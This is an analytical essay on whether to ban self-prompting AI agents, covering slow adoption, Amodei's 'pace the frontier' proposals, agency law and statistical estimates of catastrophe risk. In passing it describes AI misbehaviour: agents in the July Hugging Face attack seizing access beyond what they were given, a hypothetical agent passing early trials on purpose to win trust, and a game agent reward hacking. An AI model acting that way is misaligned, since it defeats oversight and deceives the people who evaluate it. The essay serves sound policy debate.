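The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call such technologies "normal", even though these transformed the world, because people absorbed them gradually through existing institutions. They separate capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A loss of control requires two steps: growing capability has to give AI systems great power, and those systems then have to act against human interests. People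 who fear superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unstoppable and try to prevent the second by giving AI good values. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first step, by limiting what systems are allowed to affect.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI should be compared with people who use AI, rather than, as is usual, with an unaided human brain, because people have always become more able by using tools. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that evolution put no pressure on humans to be perfect forecasters, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this misses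 their point, which is about people with good data and simple computational tools.

Their prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. A system that talked people into giving to charity wouldn't refute it, since people often give willingly. But an agent that needed human help could get it without that kind of persuasion, by offering a good wage.

### Slow adoption and what happened in 2026

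The most influential part of the argument is that new technology takes decades to change society. Factory owners got little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals that used a tool from the software company Epic to predict sepsis found that it missed two thirds of cases. The tool had done well in the company's own tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which meant the doctor already suspected it. The number of people who use AI can also overstate how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

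The economic side of this prediction was holding up well in spring 2026. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a later essay by the pair, reports that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted it. US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

Slow adoption is less reassuring about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". In the July attack on Hugging Face, no human attacker even chose the target. The agents caused the harm while the company that built them was evaluating them, before slow adoption by customers could make any difference. This is a problem for the central claim of Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is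 developed". They could reply that running an agent in a leaky test environment is a form of deployment and that the failure was one of ordinary computer security. But if deployment begins when a developer first switches an agent on, slow adoption gives the rest of society no time to prepare.

### Control without a human at every step

Narayanan and Kapoor consider having a person approve every action an extreme form of control and usually a poor one. Either the person starts approving actions without scrutiny, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what its task requires. For instance, a company could let a coding agent choose which bug reports to work on but limit its power by allowing it to change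 only a copy of the software, halting it automatically if it deletes too many files, and making every change reversible.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want people to leave both setting tasks and checking work to AI. They expect specifying tasks and overseeing AI to take up more of human work, and they warn that letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end will be "an ever-present temptation" that makes systems harder to understand and control. Supporters of a prohibition would agree, but they want a law to prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect businesses to hold back once they find that badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes, with regulation filling the gaps.

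The best evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" that markets reward safety comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper acknowledges that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Self-verifying agents could resemble either case. Everyone notices when an agent crashes a website, but if it approves slightly worse code every week for a year, its owner may not find out, and then the market can't punish the failure.

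Like Cohen, they single out reinforcement learning that pursues one objective over a long period as a design prone to misalignment (pursuing something other than what its developer or user intended). In a boat-racing game, for example, one agent learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. But they expect agents of this kind to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world, and they think a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones.

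Cohen answers that a capable agent would pass those early trials on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. So this part of the dispute depends on whether methods of detecting deception improve faster than the ability to deceive. Narayanan and Kapoor's staged-trust argument also assumes that an agent has only the access people gave it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face took access for themselves.

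### Resilience instead of restriction

If nobody can tell which view of AI is right, governments could look for policies that do some good under either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Examples include stronger cybersecurity, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a requirement to report accidents. They would counter AI-written phishing emails by improving email filters and browser protections, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

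They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning rules that restrict who may build powerful AI. If only a few companies could build it, thousands of products would depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses, just as the many computers running Windows once shared flaws that let worms spread. Fewer outside researchers could study the models, and defenders would lose tools they need. They also doubt that governments could enforce such rules.

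These objections apply most directly to licensing a few developers. A prohibition that covered everybody would not reserve advanced agents for a privileged few, and it could leave ordinary models open to all. But it would still deprive defenders of agents they might use, while lawbreakers might keep theirs.

Resilience also depends on government. In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor complained of "sclerosis in the federal government" and warned that if policymakers didn't invest in resilience, events would force them into harsher and less effective measures. That September, Parekh (2026) found in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that governments were mostly still debating, drafting and waiting. Some resilience measures could also do harm if fears about superintelligence are justified. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that spreading open models would then make dangerous systems harder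 to contain.

They doubt that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that do the same in turn, would lead to superintelligence, because a better design doesn't remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation or the need to experiment in the real world. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if such self-improvement happens.

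Opinion is very divided on whether self-improving, superintelligent AI is coming. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport calls self-improvement "a rhetorical crutch" and says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has said that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang sees unreleased work that Newport doesn't, but he also has a product to promote.

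### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

AI agents that set their own tasks and check their own work have never caused extinction, so a ban needs some reason to think that they might. Campaigners often give a probability of extinction as that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that these figures are guesses and that governments should not act on them.

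An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and have a physical model that connects the two. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither a set of similar events nor a reliable theory, so they use their judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, with the middle half of the experts ranging from 0.25% to 12%. Among forecasters with strong records on other questions, the median was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

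Track records don't settle who is right. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the two forecast separate sets of events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one came out ahead on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The number is that high largely because using separate sets adds a great deal of luck to the comparison. If both forecast the same events, roughly 80,000 forecasts would be enough, but nobody makes that many forecasts of this sort either.

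Opponents of a prohibition also suspect that forecasts err towards alarm. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups already concerned about extinction.

The argument undermines any claim that 10% is a measurement. It is weaker as a case against a ban, because if we don't know the risk, we also don't know that it is small. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compares it to an alien invasion in Mounk's interview, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He says the probability appears to be fairly low, but he has no better set of past cases than the people he disagrees with. A government also doesn't always need an exact figure. Even the 0.38% estimate, applied to eight billion people, would mean about 30 million expected deaths, and a government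 would need good grounds to treat the true figure as thousands of times smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that AI catastrophe is a "speculative" risk whose true probability may be zero, and that research could find out. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations resolved the question. Observing an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit us, but if the only way to learn whether very capable agents are dangerous is to build them, the research is itself risky.

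Opponents of a prohibition also make an argument from political principle, which is harder to answer. They say a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary could fairly object to a ban. But someone who thinks the danger is real could use the same principle to object to being exposed to it without consent, and the state can't satisfy both people.

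Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more moderate. It is sceptical of estimates of doom and finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, but it accepts that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage. If so, a rule about who prompts the AI would not cover some of its worst uses, including those where a human criminal gives every instruction.

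### The benefits a ban would sacrifice

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded in a statement of 3 September 2026 that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake". He said more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific discoveries, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He argued that safety research should proceed alongside development, because the benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks "remain speculative", and added that China would not stop developing AI.

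Delay could do serious harm. If a more capable system would find a treatment five years sooner, a ban would mean that people die in those five years whom the treatment could have saved. But Castro weighs the dangers of future AI against the tangible benefits of AI that already exists, which a ban on future systems would leave in place unless legislators drafted it badly. The benefits that a ban would prevent are forecasts, just as the dangers are. If a prediction of catastrophe is too speculative to act on, he needs to explain why a prediction of medical breakthroughs is not.

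Other opponents cite the history of regulation. In testimony to Congress, the policy analyst Adam Thierer credited light regulation for America's success in digital technology and blamed heavy regulation for Europe's weakness. Thierer may be right about e-commerce, although Europe also has less venture capital and a more divided market. His comparison also concerns broad rules for a whole industry, and a narrow ban on one type of system might have different effects.

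Some Democrats make the innovation argument too. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, Congressman Liccardo (2026) opposed Sanders's earlier call for a moratorium on building data centres, arguing that no amount of regulation would stop AI and that slowing down would let China write the rules. Liccardo still wanted his party to address job losses, and he criticised President Trump's "all-gas approach".

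The Trump administration's reasons are mainly about national advantage. The president's executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to sustain American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Those goals support building powerful AI that does what Americans tell it to do much more than they support building AI that decides for itself what to do, because a country gains no advantage from a system it can't control.

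## The case for permitting such systems under limits

Someone can take Cohen's argument seriously without wanting a ban. The middle position lets developers keep building agents that set their own tasks, but slows the most dangerous use of them and makes somebody answerable for what the agents do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for a version of it in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). His critics often point out that the limits would bind his own company.

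### Slowing down without stopping

Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies should slow down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, which he attributes mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one behind that attack but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

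He thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023. Models then could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so trying to make them safer would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment.

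His September plan had three steps. First, each company that builds the most capable models would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

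In the second essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. Only the first has much to do with feasibility, and it counts against a pause by America alone but not one that China joined. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant. If he would, he disagrees with supporters of a ban mainly about diplomacy. Otherwise, his other two reasons must justify opposing a pause by themselves.

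The third and least developed reason is Amodei's argument that the odds of disaster from building AI aren't fixed like those of a dice roll. They depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how far care can reduce the risk. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks it is possible, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

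Amodei's conditions on China also limit how much he could slow AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and better protecting models from theft. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But a slowdown that uses up this lead can continue only while the lead lasts, so his safety plan depends partly on whether the export controls work.

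### Five principles for a law

The second essay proposes legislation that would apply to frontier companies and leave smaller ones alone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) describe its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
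2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, an arrangement Amodei borrows from banking supervision.
4. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
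5. Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain thresholds of capability without safety and security to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no values and would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Covering internal use matters because a law limited to released products would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

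The fourth principle comes closest to the prohibition the reader wanted. Amodei distinguishes between AI that helps researchers and full recursive self-improvement, in which a system builds its successor without human involvement. Such a system would be prompting and verifying itself in the most consequential way, since it would decide what its successor should be like and whether it had turned out well. In a post that Common Dreams reproduces, Amodei says the speed limit is meant "to make sure humans stay in the loop of AI development". The fourth principle would not affect an agent that finds and fixes bugs in accounting software overnight.

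A waiting period doesn't by itself put a human in the loop, though. Once it ended, this principle would let the new model do as much of the work on its successor as the company liked. People would gain time to study each new model, and could ask the agency for more if they disliked what they found.

### What a 90-day wait would permit

The effect of a wait depends on how long each generation takes to build. Suppose a company has just trained a new model, nobody works on its successor until the wait is over, and building the successor then takes a fixed time. The table uses invented build times to show how many new generations the company could complete in two years (730 days).

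| Time to build each generation | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 days | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 90 days | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 days | 24 | 8 | 6 |

The faster the company can build, the more the wait slows it down. Even if AI could build a successor instantly, a 90-day wait would limit the company to eight generations in two years. This is presumably why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from accelerating out of control.

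But the proposal restricts only the new model, so the company could keep using the previous one. Suppose a generation takes 90 days to build with the new model's help, and the previous model works 80% as fast. By the end of a 90-day wait, the previous model has done 72 days' worth of work, and the new one needs 18 more days to finish. Each generation then takes 108 days, and the company completes six in two years instead of four. If the build took only 30 days with the new model, the previous one could do it in 37.5. The successor would be ready before the new model was allowed to help, so the wait would no longer limit the company to eight generations.

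*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds a similar effect in a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continues with a model that is only slightly less capable. The exact figures depend on the forecasters' guesses about how much AI speeds up research, but the reason for the small effect holds whenever two successive models are about equally useful to researchers.

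The 14-day figure matters because Anthropic has chosen that period for its own voluntary trial. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he raised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, even if nobody does any work during them.

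Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the longer waits are inadequate too. According to Common Dreams, he says Amodei's policies would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

The proposal partly answers this, because an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic may also lengthen its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and Amodei says even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. A wait could also be useful without delaying superintelligence much. If evaluators needed a month to discover that a model was sabotaging research, a 60-day wait would let them find out before the model worked on its successor, but a 14-day wait would not. Still, Amodei argued for slowing down because it could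 give researchers an extra year or two, and Yoon and the modellers are probably right that waits of this length would not.

Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. This shows that a leading company can tolerate a six-week delay. Diario TI notes, however, that Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

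### Judging models one at a time

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to regulating models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so a company could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. Cohen's argument about testing supports the same conclusion.

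Embedded evaluators are the best answer in Amodei's plan. They would examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, so they might notice that a reward encouraged deception before any model learned to hide it. But thezvi says that companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that legislators could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and has a separate policy that he regards as the real one.

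The waiting period is less vulnerable to this objection because it would apply even to a model that had passed every test. Somebody would still have to decide which models were "much more capable", and a company might avoid the rule by training a series of slightly better models. The harder decision would come at the end of the wait. If the agency couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous, the company could go ahead unless the agency asked for more time.

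The agency would also have to work quickly. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to a tree. Legislators could give a slow agency enough time by extending the wait until it was satisfied. But if Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can make the judgement reliably, an honest agency might never be satisfied, in which case the wait would amount to a ban.

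### Promises, audits and lobbying

AI companies have already promised some of what Amodei wants. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so a company that signed and then dismissed its auditor would mainly risk bad publicity.

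Illinois has made auditing a legal duty through SB 315. This is more dependable than a signature on the accord, because a company can't escape a legal duty by changing its mind. An audit by itself only produces information, but Amodei's second principle would add the power to block a model if the results are bad. He thinks compliance has to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

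Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, agrees with many of these proposals but doesn't believe Anthropic will fight for them. He points out that the company's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, a draft the industry produced in October. Common Dreams reports that the bill would override certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. The essay proposes nearly the opposite on both points.

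Bullock thinks Anthropic's explanation is that the bill was a mistake, which he doesn't find plausible. In the company's defence, it had published a stricter framework before the second essay. According to The Decoder, that framework would require companies to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, let an agency block risky models, and have Congress override state law only with federal rules at least as strict. But Bullock already grants that Anthropic says sensible things, so another sensible document does little to answer him. As a fairer test, he proposes that someone draft the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

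Others object to an AI company having this much influence over the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition between AI companies is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower one. He wrote this after the first essay. In the second, Amodei says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and asks for binding law. That answers part of the objection, although companies would still lobby over who sets the capability thresholds and how high. These concerns make Congress less likely to pass the essay's version of a waiting period, though they don't make a waiting period a bad idea.

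### Treating AI as somebody's agent

An agent could follow every rule about training and testing and still cheat a shopkeeper while working for a customer, and someone would have to pay for the harm. Amodei wants existing liability law to keep applying, so that companies that comply with AI regulations are still responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines what the law and economics of delegation, which scholars and judges developed for people acting on behalf of others, can contribute to the problem.

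In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, how often it should report back, whether it may pass some of the work to other agents, or who is liable if something goes wrong.

People who delegate work often choose agents who know more or have more time than they do, and the same advantages make those agents hard to check. Kolt identifies problems of information, authority and loyalty. In the retail example, the agent knows what it told the suppliers and the user doesn't. The user never said whether the agent could borrow money. If the agent starts pursuing sales at any cost, it may no longer be serving the user's interests, even though the sales figures look excellent. When the agent delegates part of the job to another agent, it becomes even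 harder for the user to see what is happening.

The common law deals with these problems by giving both sides duties. A human agent must be loyal, stay within the authority the principal has granted, and pass on relevant information, while the principal is generally responsible for what the agent does within that authority. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the law, defines agency as a relationship in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". Both must be persons, and both must consent. Today's AI systems are not legal persons, and one that had escaped its user's control would also fail the control requirement. Kolt therefore draws principles from agency law for governing software.

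The usual remedies may not transfer well either. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might fail for AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret and that work at unprecedented speed and scale. A commission motivates a salesperson who wants money, which software has no use for. If training has made an agent pursue a score, tying that score to profit recreates the agent that Cohen fears. A manager can read an employee's emails, but few people will read the record of an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a morning. The threat of a lawsuit may deter the company behind an agent without affecting the agent itself.

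Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity (serving people besides the user), visibility and liability. Visibility would make liability easier to apply. If the hourly routine that finds and fixes bugs deleted a customer's records, nobody would have chosen the task that caused the damage, but a reliable log could show who wrote the standing instruction and who gave the agent access to the records. A court could hold one of them responsible without deciding whether that person had "prompted" the agent, a question that would have to be settled under a prohibition on self-prompting.

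Liability works only after the harm, and only if someone can pay for it. It suits harms like deleted records much better than Amodei's botnet, and it is no use against extinction. Amodei himself says that liability alone can't ensure safety. Kolt also co-wrote the *Science* article that called for a ban on sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Liability and a ban are compatible, since a government could make people pay for the mistakes of ordinary agents and still ban agents whose mistakes nobody could pay for.

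## What the absence of precedent does and does not show

A ban on agents whose mistakes nobody could pay for needs some reason to expect such mistakes. The reader who proposed a prohibition argued only that something can be possible even if it has never happened. That is correct, but it is far from enough to justify a law.

### Bread, chickens and impossibility

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what justifies expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's reasoning as a dilemma. Logic alone can't justify the expectation, because there is no contradiction in an ordinary-looking loaf poisoning us. Experience can't justify it either, because every argument from experience assumes that the cases we haven't seen will resemble the ones we have, which is what needs justifying.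 Hume didn't advise giving up such expectations, which he attributed to habit rather than reasoning.

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell gives the example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. *Principle of induction*, an extract from the same chapter, describes belief in the uniformity of nature as the belief that everything falls under some general law without exceptions. The chicken's life followed such a law, but not the one its experience suggested. The daily feeding was part of raising it for slaughter, so each meal brought it closer to death while giving it more reason to feel safe. An agent like Cohen's, which behaves well until it is strong enough to take control, would build up a similarly reassuring record.

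Hume's argument applies equally to the reader's prediction that humanity will flourish if nobody crosses the line, because that prediction also assumes that AI under human direction will keep behaving as it has. Anyone who wants to compare policies has to give past experience some weight and decide how much.

The reader's point also doesn't contradict Balaji Srinivasan, who accepts that somebody might overcome the limits on today's AI. Another commenter on his site, who had worked in AI for more than 30 years, made a better objection. This commenter thought most of the essay's conclusions treat the technology's limits as more or less fixed, and expected AI and robots to do most economically valuable work sooner than people outside the industry predict. That is a claim about how likely the change is, so evidence can count for or against it.

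The absence of a catastrophe can be evidence about how dangerous AI that sets its own tasks and checks its own work would be only if people have already built such AI. If they have built it in some modest form, there is a safety record, which we can interpret using probability theory.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the chance that an event will occur in the next trial if it has not occurred in any trial so far. He assumed that the event has the same unknown chance in every trial, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible (a uniform prior). After n trials without the event, its chance in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). This equals the event's frequency if two imaginary trials are added to the record, one with the event and one without, so it never falls to zero.

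If AI agents have run for 1,000 days without causing a catastrophe, the rule gives a chance of 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, that they will cause one the next day. For a longer period, we multiply the chances of getting through each trial safely. After three years without a catastrophe, these are 4/5 for the fourth year, 5/6 for the fifth and 6/7 for the sixth, which multiply to 4/7. The chance of at least one catastrophe in those three years is then 3/7, or about 43%. In general, after n trials without a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 days without a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 days is 1,000/2,001, or about 50%.

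Nobody should believe these figures. A thousand days is a little less than three years, yet counting in days gives a higher risk. If we treated the three years as a single trial, the risk over the next three would be only 33%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain the discrepancy with the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for a decade. The one who counts decades puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3, and the one who counts years puts it at 11/21. They disagree because, before looking at any data, the first assumed a quiet decade had a chance of 1/2 and the second assumed 1/11.

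Sevilla and Erdil suggest a formula that does not depend on the unit of time. After T years without a catastrophe, the chance of none in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). After three such years, the chance of a catastrophe is therefore 25% in the next year and 50% over the next three. But the formula still adds an imaginary event to the record, and they warn that it is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

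The start date makes an even bigger difference. If we count from the start of AI research in 1956, 70 quiet years give a 1 in 72 chance for the next year, whereas counting only the three quiet years since agents appeared gives 1 in 5.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* identifies a more basic problem: the rule gives any event a 50% chance in the first trial. In 2003, it would have given the Gherkin, a newly finished tower in London, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. Engineers knew the risk was lower, but the rule leaves out such knowledge. The essay recommends replacing the 50% with a starting chance taken from similar cases or, failing that, from common sense. The table shows how three years without an incident would change several starting chances.

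| Chance of catastrophe in the first year | Chance over three years, before any record | Chance over the next three years, after three quiet ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 75% | 43% |
| 1 in 10 | 25% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.94% | 2.86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2994% | 0.2985% |

The lack of a disaster so far should reassure people who expected one almost at once, but it hardly affects anyone who already thought the risk was small. Someone who first put the annual risk at 1 in 10 would need 990 years without a disaster to lower that estimate to 1 in 1,000, where someone else might have started. So the record can't yet settle their disagreement.

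The grant-maker Open Philanthropy faced the same difficulty in a report on when artificial general intelligence might arrive. The report's method requires a forecaster to choose the chance of success on the first trial, the number of imaginary successes to add, the start date and the definition of a trial. These are all judgements about the world, and when the record is short, they largely determine the answer.

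### The rule of three

Doctors have a simpler way to bound the risk of a complication they have never seen. If none of n patients suffered it, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If each patient's risk is p, the chance that all n avoid the complication is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher risk would make a record with no complications surprising.

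After 1,000 days without a catastrophe, the limit is 0.3% a day. At that rate, a catastrophe within the next 1,000 days would be about 95% likely. We would also see the same record if the risk were zero. For three years without a catastrophe, the formula gives a limit of 100% a year, which is useless. Eypasch and colleagues restrict the formula to samples of more than 30, and an exact calculation for three years gives 63% a year.

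These limits make bad estimates. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug companies using the rule can list side effects that nobody observed in a trial as more common than they are. Small trials make this worse. For the same drug, 100 patients without the side effect give a limit of 3%, while 10,000 give 0.03%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that using such limits in further calculations about what to do can backfire. It advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative", which means using everything one knows about the risk and stating how uncertain the result is.

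*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to AI agents, since a lack of reported harm may only mean that nobody noticed the slower kinds of damage.

### A record of something else

Both rules treat the trials as alike. Henderson explains that statisticians call observations "exchangeable" when their order makes no difference to their probability, as with balls drawn from an urn and put back each time. She notes that this is a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the future resembles the past. AI doesn't satisfy exchangeability very well, because companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

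People have also supervised nearly all the systems in the record, at least to some extent, and the reader fears losing that supervision. Suppose a learner has driven for 1,000 days without a crash, always beside an instructor who has a second brake pedal. We can infer little about how the learner would drive alone unless we know how often the instructor braked. If the instructor never braked, the learner is probably safe, but if the instructor braked twice a day, the record mainly shows that the instructor was good. Similarly, the number of times people had to reject or reverse what an AI agent did is more informative than the number of days without a catastrophe.

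Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which past cases to count the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ between them. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also arises for people who don't define probability as a frequency. A self-directed AI agent is a new technology, and people have introduced thousands of technologies without wiping themselves out. If it became much more capable than humans, it would also be a bit like a new species competing with an older one, and older species have often died out. The risk looks tiny if we compare AI with other technologies and large if we compare it with rival species. Counting more cases can't settle which comparison is better, because the disagreement is about which similarities matter.

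*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when somebody makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. A company could learn from thousands of runs how often its unsupervised coding agents delete the wrong files, but it couldn't learn the probability of human extinction this way.

### Whether survivors can trust their own history

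Nobody can look back on human extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this distorts the record of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. Anyone studying the past will find no event that killed everyone, however common such events are, and so will underestimate the risk.

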